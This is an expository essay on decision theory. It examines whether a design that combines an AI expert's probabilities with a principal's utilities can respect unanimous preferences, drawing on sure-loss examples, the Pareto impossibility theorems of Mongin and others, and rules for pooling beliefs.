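Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The AI gives the event a probability of 0.9 and buys a ticket for 0.85 with the principal's money. The principal gives the event a probability of 0.6 and sells an identical ticket for 0.65. Each expects to make 0.05.

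| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys for 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| Principal sells for 0.65 | −0.35 | +0.65 |
| Her total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The principal loses 0.20 whatever happens, and a dealer who took the other side of both trades would gain 0.20. Neither the principal nor the AI made a mistake by using their own probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about what such a loss proves. Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, imagined a husband who puts the chance of rain at 25 per cent and a wife who puts it at 50 per cent. A bookie offers each a bet that they consider fair. The husband wins $1 if it stays dry and loses $3 if it rains, while the wife wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it stays dry. Together they lose $1 whether or not it rains. Christensen thought it obvious that a married couple may reasonably disagree about rain, so he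 concluded that a sure loss for the pair doesn't make either irrational. Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple who had a joint bank account and could talk to each other would hardly be rational if they kept making such bets.

Easwaran and Stern largely side with Rowbottom in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. They argue that a group is at fault for such a loss if its members share the value they are losing and can coordinate. In one of their examples, two congressmen from the same party disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Each ties the party's fortunes to his own forecast, so it gains one point in the polls if he is right and loses two if he is wrong. The party loses a point either way, even though no bookie is involved, and the two men should have coordinated to prevent this. If one of them had belonged to the opposing party, he would have had no reason to prevent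 the loss. If the law had barred them from discussing strategy, the loss would have been unfortunate but not irrational.

The principal and an expert with no interests of its own meet both conditions, because only the principal's results matter and the two can talk to each other. The sure loss is therefore a fault in how the designer has divided control, even though the principal's disagreement with the AI may be reasonable.

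Using any single probability for both trades would have avoided the sure loss, so the loss is no argument for using the AI's. With 0.9, she would have bought a ticket and sold none. With 0.6, she would have sold one and bought none, and with 0.75 she would have done neither. Even a wildly inaccurate figure such as 0.1 would have avoided the sure loss.

A computer that saw both trades could also block the pair without choosing a probability, because the pair loses money in every state. This is enough when one system can see all the trades. But Easwaran and Stern point out that people who plan ahead don't know which options each of them will face. They need to agree on how large a possible gain must be to justify a possible loss, which amounts to agreeing on a probability. Easwaran and Stern call such agreed probabilities "institutional credences" and contrast them with each person's private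 opinions. The patient could accept 0.9 as an institutional credence for every decision about her operation while privately doubting it. This would protect her from the sure loss, but she would still privately reject some of the decisions.

*Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (Van den Steen, 2010) studies who should control a project when people disagree about the right course of action. In his model, people value control because they think their own decisions are better, and they value it more when they disagree more. Keeping control of the operation is worth 0.1 to the patient in this sense. He finds that complementary decisions should tend to be held by the same person, and that control should go with a larger share of the income. Since the patient bears all the consequences of her treatment, this favours leaving the decisions to her. But she values control because she trusts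 her own forecast, so the argument won't persuade a doctor who thinks that forecast is wrong.

Dividing control is much safer when the decisions depend on unrelated events. Easwaran and Stern describe a man who believes that his town's main street runs east to west, that the railway runs north to south, and that the two are parallel. The inconsistency does him no harm because he uses one belief to get around town and the other to travel to distant cities. An AI could likewise manage the patient's savings while she made her own medical decisions, unless its investments depended on whether she would be well enough to return to work. Before dividing control, a designer should list the uncertain events that each decision depends on. Decisions that share an event should go to one party or use the same probability for that event.

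## Testing the combination against unanimous preference

The combined decision goes against one person's preference when it sends the patient into surgery, but it can also go against everyone's. Suppose a principal can bet against the firm that owns her AI adviser. In state s she gains 1 and the firm loses 1, and in any other state the payoffs are reversed. If they don't bet, both get 0. She gives s a probability of 0.8. The firm trusts its AI, which gives s a probability of 0.2.

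She expects to gain 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 from the bet. The firm thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it also expects to gain 0.6, and both want to bet. Using the AI's 0.2 probability that she wins with her payoffs gives the bet an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the combined decision is to decline it.

| Probability of s | Value of the bet with her payoffs | Value of the bet with the firm's payoffs |
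|---|---|---|
| Hers, 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| The AI's, 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The *ex ante Pareto principle* requires that if everyone concerned prefers one act to another before they know the true state, the collective ranking place that act higher too. The combined decision violates this principle here. Swapping the roles doesn't help, because her probability and the firm's payoffs give an expected payoff of −0.6.

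The bet is a milder version of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Fighting is worthwhile only for a man whose chance of winning, by his own estimate, is above five-sixths (about 83 per cent). Each man thinks his chance is at least 85 per cent, so both want to fight. Economists call this agreement *spurious unanimity* because the men want the same act for incompatible reasons.

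### Whose agreement counts

The principle applies to "everyone concerned", so a designer has to know who that is. An AI may have no utilities, as Bengio and colleagues intend for their Predictor. If it has none and nobody else has a stake, only the principal's preference counts, and the principle requires only that the designer respect it. The earlier result about persistent disagreement already covers that case. The impossibility theorems about groups don't apply to it, because they need at least two parties with different utilities.

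Even if the AI has no utilities, its owner usually does. Suppose the firm that owns the hospital's AI also insures the patient and would have to pay for her operation. She refuses surgery because she puts its chance of success at 0.6. The firm accepts the AI's estimate of 0.9 but would rather save the money. The combined decision is to operate, which both oppose, so it violates the ex ante Pareto principle. But the insurer's wish to save money hardly strengthens her case for refusing. If the design exists only to serve her, operating is wrong, if at all, because it overrides her refusal.

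The firm's agreement matters more when the design is meant to serve both parties, as it might in a joint venture. An AI's agreement matters more if it has aims of its own and those aims deserve weight. One expert may also advise many principals, who can all share a belief that the expert rejects, as might happen when a town asks an AI about flooding.

### Raiffa's panel

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa described a conflict of this kind in 1968. In his example, a decision maker consults a panel of experts who each supply probabilities and utilities. As Gilboa and colleagues recount it, every expert may prefer one option while another has the higher expected utility when calculated from the panel's average probabilities and average utilities. Raiffa thought the decision maker should follow the averages.

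Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, gives a version with two people, two states and two options, x and y.

| | Probability of state 1 | x in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 1 | y in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Alice and Bob both like y because each expects the state in which y suits them, state 2 for Alice and state 1 for Bob. There are several ways to combine their probabilities and utilities.

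| Probabilities from | Utilities from | Value of x | Value of y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 4.4 | 5.0 | y |
| Bob | Bob | 4.1 | 6.9 | y |
| Average | Average | 6.0 | 4.45 | x |
| Alice | Bob | 7.6 | 3.4 | x |
| Bob | Alice | 7.9 | 2.5 | x |

Of these, only the rows that take both inputs from the same person lead to the option that Alice and Bob both want. Better forecasts wouldn't change the result when utilities are averaged. The average utility of x is higher than that of y in both states, so x would have the higher expected utility whatever probability an AI supplied.

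Gilboa and colleagues compare the panel with their duel, but Metschl doubts the two are alike. Society can form its own view about a duel, whereas Raiffa's decision maker has only the experts' opinions, and so has less justification for ignoring a recommendation they all make. A design with an AI expert is closer to the duel in this respect, because the AI's forecast comes from neither Alice nor Bob.

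### Why shared probabilities remove the conflict

Suppose Alice and Bob both come to trust an AI that gives state 1 a probability of 0.45. Alice now values x at 6.15 and y at 3.75, while Bob values x at 5.85 and y at 5.15. Both prefer x, which also has the higher expected value under their average utilities. No shared probability would make them both prefer y, because Alice prefers it only if the probability of state 1 is below 0.25, and Bob only if it is above 0.5.

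This is an instance of a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It assumes that each person, and the observer who chooses for them all, ranks lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes *Pareto indifference*: if everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the observer. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives,

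u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, summed over all persons i.

Harsanyi used the result to defend utilitarianism, although the theorem alone doesn't determine the weights. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, the theorem assumes that everyone faces the same lotteries and so agrees on the probabilities.

That agreement removes the conflict. If everyone uses the probabilities p, the collective value of an act is the sum over states of p(s) times the sum over people of aᵢuᵢ. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so this equals the weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. With positive weights, an act that is better for each person must have a higher total. When people use different probabilities, the collective value no longer equals that weighted sum, and everyone can rate an act as better even though its collective value is lower.

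People who share probabilities can still want different things. At a shared probability of 0.6, Alice wants x and Bob wants y, and the choice depends on how much weight each gets. In the bet between the principal and the firm, any shared probability except 0.5 would make one of them want the bet and the other decline it. They would then have an ordinary conflict of interest, and the combined decision couldn't violate a unanimous preference because there wouldn't be one.

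Harsanyi didn't worry about disagreement because he held that rational people with the same information will have the same beliefs. Metschl notes that a theorem by Robert Aumann supports him. It shows that if two Bayesians start from the same prior probabilities, their current probabilities must be equal whenever these are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. But people can start from different priors, and as Metschl observes, a decision often can't wait until they have exchanged everything they know. A designer can rely on Harsanyi's theorem if the principals already trust the expert, but not if the design is meant to handle cases in which they don't.

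### Three impossibility theorems

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who consults a panel before deciding which new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to learn the experts' probabilities, so he asks how they rank the policies. He wants his own ranking to respect theirs wherever they are unanimous and to follow expected utility theory, as each of theirs does. The paradox is that he usually can't have both unless he copies one expert. An AI would be in the same position if it learned only how several people rank whole acts, as Benavoli and colleagues' robot does for one person.

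The name applies to a family of theorems with different assumptions and therefore different implications for a design that takes beliefs from one party and values from another.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and to make a Pareto optimal choice, which rules out choosing an act when everyone prefers another available act. They proved that one member must then dictate the group's beliefs.

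A split design already has a dictator for beliefs, namely the expert. The theorem shows that such a dictator is necessary to guarantee Pareto optimality, but the bet against the firm shows that having one isn't enough. The theorem also rules out an obvious repair. Replacing the expert's forecast with a compromise between the expert's and the principal's forecasts, while still aggregating values separately, cannot guarantee Pareto optimality.

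Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish published a more direct result in 1989. They considered two people who differ in both probabilities and utilities, and asked which pairs of probabilities and utilities respect every strict preference the two people share. Except when the two people's utilities are exactly opposite, only each person's own pair does. If the AI's owner shares its forecast, the theorem rules out combining the AI's probabilities with the principal's utilities. It also rules out combining the principal's probabilities with the owner's utilities, and any average of the two pairs.

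In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) extended the analysis to any number of people within Savage's theory. He asked what is possible for one fixed set of preferences, so a single group that disagrees is enough to create a problem for a designer, even if most groups agree. His results depend on which version of the Pareto principle the rule has to satisfy.

| Version | Requirement | Result when beliefs and utilities are diverse enough |
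|---|---|---|
| Weak | If everyone strictly prefers f to g, so does the group | Both halves must come from the same person |
| Strong | If nobody prefers g to f and someone strictly prefers f, so does the group | No rule is possible |

The weak version already excludes rules that combine one party's beliefs with another's values. The strong version also excludes a rule that uses only the principal's beliefs and values. Suppose the principal is a patient who doesn't care who pays for her treatment, but her insurer does. The strong version requires the rule to prefer the arrangement that is cheaper for the insurer, while a rule based only on her utilities is indifferent. A hospital could still satisfy the strong version by following her ranking and letting the insurer break ties, though such a rule isn't expected utility maximisation.

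### A proof for two people

The proof in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* is short when there are two people, here called the principal, P, and the firm, F. Each has probabilities and utilities, and the rule must have its own single set of probabilities p and utilities u. We assume Pareto indifference, allow lotteries as prizes, and set every utility scale so that "nothing changes" is worth 0.

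Harsanyi's reasoning applies to whole acts as well as to lotteries. There must therefore be fixed weights *a* and *b* such that the rule's value for any act is *a* times the principal's expected utility plus *b* times the firm's. The weights can't both be zero, or the rule would rank all acts equally.

Now take an act that yields a prize r in state s and changes nothing in any other state. Its value gives

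p(s)·u(r) = a·p_P(s)·u_P(r) + b·p_F(s)·u_F(r).

An act that yields r in every state gives

u(r) = a·u_P(r) + b·u_F(r).

Multiply the second equation by p(s) and subtract the first:

a·[p(s) − p_P(s)]·u_P(r) + b·[p(s) − p_F(s)]·u_F(r) = 0.

This has to hold for every prize and every state. Choose two prizes that the firm finds equally good but the principal doesn't. Write the equation for each and subtract one from the other. The firm's term cancels, which leaves

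a·[p(s) − p_P(s)] = 0.

Prizes that only the firm cares about give b·[p(s) − p_F(s)] = 0 in the same way. If a and b were both non-zero, the rule's probabilities would have to equal both the principal's and the firm's, which is impossible because these differ. So one weight is zero. If the firm's weight is zero, the rule has the principal's probabilities, and its utilities are hers on a different scale. The weak Pareto principle also requires a to be positive, so that the rule doesn't reverse her preferences. The strong principle requires both weights to be positive, so no rule can satisfy it.

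The step with two prizes fails if the principal's and the firm's utilities are the same or exactly opposite. The opening bet is an exception because the firm loses whatever the principal wins, so their utilities are exactly opposite. A rule for that bet could use her utilities with any probability of s from 0.8 to 1 and never reject an act they both prefer. This doesn't help the designer, because every forecast in that range is at least as far from the AI's 0.2 as her own is. The duel isn't an exception, because each man minds dying five times as much as he would enjoy winning.

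A split design also fails for a simpler reason, which the insured patient illustrates. Whenever the principal prefers one option and the combined decision is another, we can add to her preferred option a benefit for the firm that doesn't affect her and is large enough to make the firm prefer that option too. This changes neither her ranking nor the combined ranking, since both use her utilities. She and the firm now prefer the same option, but the combined decision is still the other one.

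### Averaging expected utilities instead

One way to respect unanimity is to calculate each person's expected utility using their own probabilities before combining the results. *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* derives this rule without assuming that the group as a whole follows expected utility theory. Its main condition is independence in how the group weighs its members' expected utilities. The group's value for an act is then a weighted average of the expected utilities its members assign to it. With equal weights, the bet against the firm scores 0.6, and Alice and Bob's option y beats x by 5.95 to 4.25.

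The drawback is that the group no longer values prizes consistently. In the bet, the rule multiplies the principal's utility by 0.8 and the firm's by 0.2 if s is true, and does the reverse if s is false. It therefore counts a benefit to her four times as heavily as an equal benefit to the firm if s is true, and a quarter as heavily if s is false, although the benefit is worth the same to her in both cases. People who consider a state likely get more say over what happens in it. The rule also gives the expert no separate role, so if the AI has no utilities, its forecast affects the result only by changing someone else's probabilities.

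Mongin examines whether treating those shifting weights as state-dependent utilities would solve the paradox. If the theory puts no limit on how utility may vary with the state, a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities is an acceptable ranking, and it respects every unanimous preference. But infinitely many probability distributions then fit that ranking, as they fitted the patient's refusal. Mongin doesn't consider this a real solution, because it removes the paradox by giving up on a determinate set of beliefs. To combine an expert's probabilities with anything else, a designer must be able to tell which numbers are probabilities.

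He therefore turns to the imaginary choices that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind use to pin down a person's utilities, and requires the collective ranking to respect unanimity about these as well as about real choices. The impossibility then returns, but only within certain sets of states. If people's utilities are independent in every state in a set, meaning that each person cares about some difference between prizes that matters to nobody else, the collective must adopt one person's relative probabilities within that set. If each person's values stay constant across several states but their probabilities are independent, the collective must adopt one person's utilities in those states.

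An example with two holidaymakers shows why the result is only partial. In good weather, one of them cares whether they go climbing or canoeing, and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither minds which of the four they do. The theorem implies that one of them is the authority on the relative chances of different kinds of good weather, but it doesn't imply this for kinds of bad weather. A rule could have a dictator for beliefs about some events, a dictator for values in others, and no clear pattern elsewhere.

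With three people, a real compromise is sometimes possible. In Mongin's example, each person rules out a different one of three states and considers the other two equally likely. The collective gives each state a probability of a third, the average of their beliefs, and doesn't adopt anyone's utilities. It still respects all their unanimous preferences. The example works because in every state one person's utilities are a weighted sum of the other two's. A small change to the numbers could destroy that relationship if there were enough different prizes.

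In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found that the conditions for a compromise between two people remain very restrictive even when utility varies with the state and can be identified. State-dependence doesn't help a design that insists on the principal's utilities and the expert's probabilities. As long as in some state the firm wants something she doesn't care about, it can still receive a bonus in that state, and the two can still agree on an option that the design rejects.

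### One expert advising many people

Suppose a town of 1,000 households asks an AI whether to build a flood wall. Each household would lose 3 units of utility if the wall is built and 10 if a flood comes without it, so building is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.3. Every household puts that chance at 0.1, and the AI puts it at 0.33. By the households' estimate, the expected loss without the wall is 1 unit each, so they unanimously oppose building. By the AI's estimate, it is 3.3 units, so combining the AI's probability with the households' utilities leads to a decision to build.

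The households have the same values and the same forecast, and they oppose the wall for the same reason, so their agreement isn't spurious. The ex ante Pareto principle requires the town to accept their forecast as well as their conclusion. Suppose each household is offered a prize that it values equally with or without a flood. It can choose to receive the prize if there is a flood, or if someone draws a red ball from a bag in which a quarter of the balls are red. Every household would choose the bag, so a rule that respects unanimity must choose it too, and can't assign a flood a probability higher than 0.25. Repeating the choice with other proportions of red balls narrows the range until only the households' forecast of 0.1 is left.

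Mongin regards this consequence as a serious objection to the principle, because it applies whatever evidence the people have. Their shared belief could be wrong even if each of them reasoned well. Suppose the chance of a flood was originally 0.05. A third of the households then noticed a blocked culvert, another third noticed a crack in the embankment, and the rest noticed that the river was unusually high. Each sign on its own raises the chance to 0.1. If the signs are independent evidence, all three together raise it to 0.33. The AI knows about all three signs, so it is right to put the chance at 0.33 even though every household puts it at 0.1.

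In that case, the best remedy is to tell the households what the others have seen. If they still say 0.1 afterwards, the conflict with the AI remains. Gilboa and colleagues would respect unanimity only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. This would resolve the problem in the duel but not the conflict here, because their condition makes the collective probability a combination of the individual ones, with coefficients that add up to one. If every household says 0.1, the collective probability must also be 0.1.

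The theorem has a stranger implication if the households disagree among themselves. Each household presumably cares about something the others don't, such as repairs to its own roof, so their utilities are independent. The last step of the two-person proof works for any number of people, and it implies that every household with a non-zero weight must have the same probabilities as the collective. For example, if the town gave weight to the households that put the risk at 0.1, it would have to give none to those that put it at 0.2. If it used the AI's 0.33 and no household shared that figure, it would have to give no weight to any household.

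## Choosing a rule when unanimity cannot be fully respected

A town that uses the AI's flood forecast has to override a preference that all of its households share. The impossibility theorems show that most rules for making decisions on behalf of several people face a similar conflict. Such a rule must either override some unanimous preferences or do without a single set of probabilities for everyone. Only some of the possible rules can use both the expert's beliefs and the principal's values.

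### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the bare fact that everyone prefers an act is no reason to choose it. Only people's reasons for preferring the act could justify choosing it, and in expected utility theory those reasons are their probabilities and utilities.

In his example, the people of a poor country are considering a bridge to a richer neighbour, and an international organisation would pay for it. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the country's old way of life will disappear, and would welcome that. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra traffic, which would make life easier for the poor and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would presumably oppose it if they accepted the first group's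 forecast.

The organisation cannot act on both sets of reasons, and the agreement doesn't show which set is better. Mongin concludes that the agreement should not count in favour of the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea. To decide, the organisation needs a forecast and a view of what the old way of life is worth.

His argument supports using the AI's probabilities in the bet between the principal and the firm, since they both want to bet only because each expects to win. It doesn't support using them when the patient refuses surgery on her own account, because there is no second person whose reasons could conflict with hers. It doesn't support using them for the flood wall either, because the households all oppose it for the same reason.

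Economists of the "ex post" school would override unanimity more often. As Mongin describes their view, unanimity is binding only once the uncertainty has been resolved or if everyone already has the same probabilities. People's utilities determine the collective utility, and the decision maker combines it with her own probabilities. These economists don't say where those probabilities should come from, so they could come from an AI. This view is the most direct defence of combining the AI's 0.9 with the patient's utilities.

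Critics reply that every consequence still leaves some uncertainty. "Recovery", for example, is a gamble on how long and how well the patient will live. If a rule respects agreement about consequences but not about gambles, its result can depend on how finely the analyst described the outcomes. The same problem arose when the patient's 0.7 for living untreated included a forecast of her illness.

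Mongin also thinks that agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and help the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both accept the bridge. Mongin would give this agreement no weight either. That seems too strict, because people who trade usually want different things from the same deal. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, discount agreement only when it depends on different beliefs. Two people who swap apples for bananas because their tastes differ both gain, and neither is mistaken, but if they bet on the price of oil because their probabilities differ, at least one of them has the wrong probability.

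### Respecting agreement about undisputed chances

In their paper on the duel, Gilboa and colleagues turn the objection to spurious unanimity into an exact condition. They call an act a lottery if everyone assigns the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires the collective to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The condition applies to choices between draws from a bag when the patient and the AI agree about the odds of drawing a winning ball, but it doesn't apply to the operation because they disagree about its odds.

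The condition holds exactly when the collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, and the collective probability is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to one. Combining probabilities this way is called *linear pooling*. To see why a condition about indifference determines how to combine beliefs, suppose everyone thinks event E is exactly as likely as not. They are then indifferent between getting a prize if E happens and getting it if E doesn't, so the collective must be indifferent too, and must give E a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this result to other probabilities.

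Nothing in the theorem requires a person to have the same weight in both averages. A designer can therefore put the full weight for beliefs on the expert and the full weight for utilities on the principal. It is easy to check that this satisfies the condition. If *f* is a lottery, the expert and the principal agree on the chance of each outcome, so

Σ p_E(s) · u_P(f(s)) = Σ p_P(s) · u_P(f(s)),

where p_E and p_P are the expert's and the principal's probabilities and u_P is her utility. The combined ranking of any two lotteries is then the same as her own. If everyone is indifferent between them, she is too, and so is the combined ranking. A hospital that operated on the insured patient would violate the ordinary Pareto principle, but not this one.

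The result depends on including the AI's belief in the average. If the town averages only the households' beliefs, it must use their 0.1. If it includes the AI's, the probability of a flood is no longer unanimous and the town may use 0.33. Someone who distrusts the AI would object to including its belief, and the theorem doesn't rebut that objection. Gilboa and colleagues also note that stronger conditions would give everyone a positive weight. If the patient's belief had a tenth of the weight, the collective probability of success would be 0.87, and the hospital would still operate.

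Linear pooling would also have kept the town's probability at 0.1 when each household had noticed only one of the three signs of flooding. Mongin gives a starker example with an urn. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each is then asked for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white one. Someone who drew a black ball will say 0.9. If both say 0.1, every weighted average is 0.1. But anyone who knows the set-up can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

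An AI that heard both answers should therefore give a probability of 1, and full weight on its belief would give the right result.

### Asking for a belief that everyone could share

The no-betting condition that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose respects more agreements. It counts a unanimous preference if everyone affected would still have that preference under a single set of probabilities, even one that nobody believes.

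Suppose Ann bets Bill a dollar that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill puts it at one-third, so each expects to gain 33 cents. If they shared a probability p, Ann would expect to gain 2p − 1 dollars and Bill 1 − 2p. These can't both be positive, so the condition gives no weight to their agreement to bet.

A rule that requires some shared belief under which everyone gains still allows many deals between people who disagree. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that would cost $1 million to start and be worth $10 million if it succeeded. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30 per cent, but agrees to supply the million in return for half the profit. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues calculate in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2013) that Barry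 gains on average if the chance is above about 18 per cent. Agnes gains at any chance above zero, so any shared belief above about 18 per cent would justify the deal to both.

A regulator could apply the condition without asking anyone for their probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that no suitable shared belief exists exactly when, under some weighting of the people involved, the trade doesn't raise their total utility in any state. With equal weights, Ann and Bill have $2 between them whatever oil costs and whether or not they bet, so their bet fails the condition. The researchers imagine a pension fund and an investment bank having to show a regulator one belief under which both would benefit from a trade.

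However, the condition depends on how the analyst lists the states. If the analyst adds a state in which the bet makes both Ann and Bill rich, there will be a shared belief that justifies the bet, even if both of them consider that state impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They could solve it by requiring the shared belief to lie between people's actual beliefs, but they hesitate because if some people are wrong, all of them might be.

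For the combined decision, this condition is much less convenient than the restricted one. It lets a designer use the AI's forecast to stop the principal's bet against the firm, but it requires the designer to respect the insured patient's refusal. She and her insurer would both still prefer not to operate if they both put the chance of success at 0.6, so the condition applies even though the AI puts it at 0.9. The condition also protects the households' refusal to build the wall and any preference of a principal who is the only person affected, since her own belief always justifies it.

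Gayer and colleagues offer a stricter test than the no-betting condition, counting an agreement only if everyone would gain according to each person's beliefs. In their example, Ada puts her company's chance of success at 90 per cent, but she would have to work 16 hours a day for three years to make it succeed. Her investor puts the chance at 30 per cent and is happy to pay, but he thinks those odds don't justify her sacrifice. The deal meets the no-betting condition because both would gain if Ada's estimate were right, but it fails the stricter test because by the investor's estimate she would not gain.

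If the AI's belief is on the list, the combined decision always passes this stricter test in choices that affect the principal. If every belief on the list implies that she would be better off with one act than another, then so does the AI's belief, which the combined decision uses to rank the acts. The test no longer protects the patient's refusal, because surgery is better for her at 0.9.

### The father and his children's degrees

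In *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity*, Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) describe a father who can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a PhD, for whichever child does better in the next school test and nothing for the other. Each child's utility is 3 for the short degree, 8 for the PhD and 0 for nothing. Each child thinks they have only a one-in-three chance of winning, which gives the contest an expected utility of about 2.7. Both therefore prefer the short degree, and it seems wrong to ignore their agreement.

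If the father averages the children's utilities, the contest is worth 4 to him whoever wins, and two short degrees are worth 3. He will therefore hold the contest whatever probability he uses, though neither child wants it. The restricted condition allows this because the children disagree about who will win. The no-betting condition also allows it, because no single probability would make both children prefer the short degree. Each child prefers it only if their own chance of winning is below three-eighths, and the two chances must add up to one.

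Billot and Vergopoulos find this as counterintuitive as letting the duel go ahead. They suspect that ignoring agreement seems natural in the duel example only because the men are too optimistic about something that could kill them.

But part of the father's problem is fairness. If each child had put their chance at one half, both would have wanted the contest, yet many parents would still have paid for two degrees because they dislike giving one child everything. An average of utilities ignores that concern. The example is a better argument for including fairness in the collective utility than for accepting every agreement that rests on conflicting forecasts.

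Billot and Vergopoulos would have the father add up each child's own expected utility instead. With equal weights, this gives 3 for the short degrees and 2.7 for the contest. They show that he can do this and still maximise expected utility if his states describe what each child believes will happen. In the most probable of these states, which has probability four-ninths, each child expects the other to win, and the contest is worth 0 to both.

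But in another of these states, which has a probability of one-ninth, each child expects to win. The calculation then counts both as getting a PhD, although the father can pay for only one. His choice respects what the children expect, but he isn't forecasting what will happen. As before, averaging expected utilities gives the expert no separate role.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicts well

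*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies the same idea to a machine that acts for two people over time and judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. Critch proves that if the machine's policy is Pareto optimal by those beliefs, the policy must shift weight towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes.

The reason is visible in the formula. At the start, the machine maximises w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂), where each person's expected utility uses their own beliefs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The part of this sum that depends on what the machine does after seeing rain is

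w₁ · P₁(rain) · E₁(U₁ | rain) + w₂ · P₂(rain) · E₂(U₂ | rain).

Once it rains, the machine therefore acts as if each person's weight had been multiplied by the probability that person gave to rain. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and the first puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. If it rains, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If they make the same forecasts every day and it keeps raining, the second person soon has almost no influence.

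| Rainy days so far | Weight of the person who said 0.8 | Weight of the person who said 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With these weights, the machine gives lower priority to the loser's health, safety and everything else she cares about, as well as her money, even though her rain forecasts had nothing to do with how much those things matter. She agreed to this because she expected to win, but after three rainy days she has good reason to want the agreement changed. The scheme therefore works only if nobody can back out.

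In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two people, each of whom values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and the other is 90 per cent sure that the tint will be green. Both would rather give the whole cake to whoever is right, which each expects to be worth 27, than share it for 20. No machine with fixed weights can do as well for both of them. But if the two tints are in fact equally likely, each will get 15 on average, less than the 20 from sharing. No shared belief would make both people prefer the gamble, so the no-betting condition would give their agreement no weight.

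The theorem applies only to persistent disagreements, like the one between the patient and the AI. Ignoring one person completely is Pareto optimal, so Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough for a fair bargain. He also warns that people may misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

This rule is almost the opposite of combining an expert's beliefs with a principal's values. If the AI has no interests of its own, the principal has all the weight and the machine uses only her beliefs, however badly she predicts. If the other party is the firm that owns the AI, accurate forecasts increase the firm's influence over the machine's goals. Suppose the firm starts with 1 per cent of the weight, and its AI always assigns twice the probability that the principal does to what then happens. After seven observations, the firm has more than half the weight. The rule is therefore unsuitable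 for anyone who separated beliefs from values to keep a capable forecaster from influencing the goals.

### Averages that survive new information

A group can form one set of probabilities by averaging its members' beliefs, but the result may depend on whether it averages before or after learning something new. Suppose two doctors advise a patient who needs at least a 0.7 chance of success. They assign different probabilities to success, fatal infection and heart failure. A scan then rules out heart failure.

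| | Success | Infection | Heart failure | Success, after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Second doctor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Linear average | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.82 or 0.69 |
| Geometric average | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.74 |

If the hospital averages the doctors' original probabilities and then updates the average on the scan, it gets 0.82 and operates. If the doctors first update on the same scan and the hospital then averages their new probabilities, it gets 0.69 and doesn't operate.

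A *geometric* average avoids this. With equal weights, the hospital takes the square root of the product of the two doctors' probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The first doctor considers success eight times as likely as infection, and the second considers them equally likely, so the geometric average makes success about 2.8 times as likely as infection. The scan changes none of these ratios, so the hospital gets the same result whether it averages before or after the scan.

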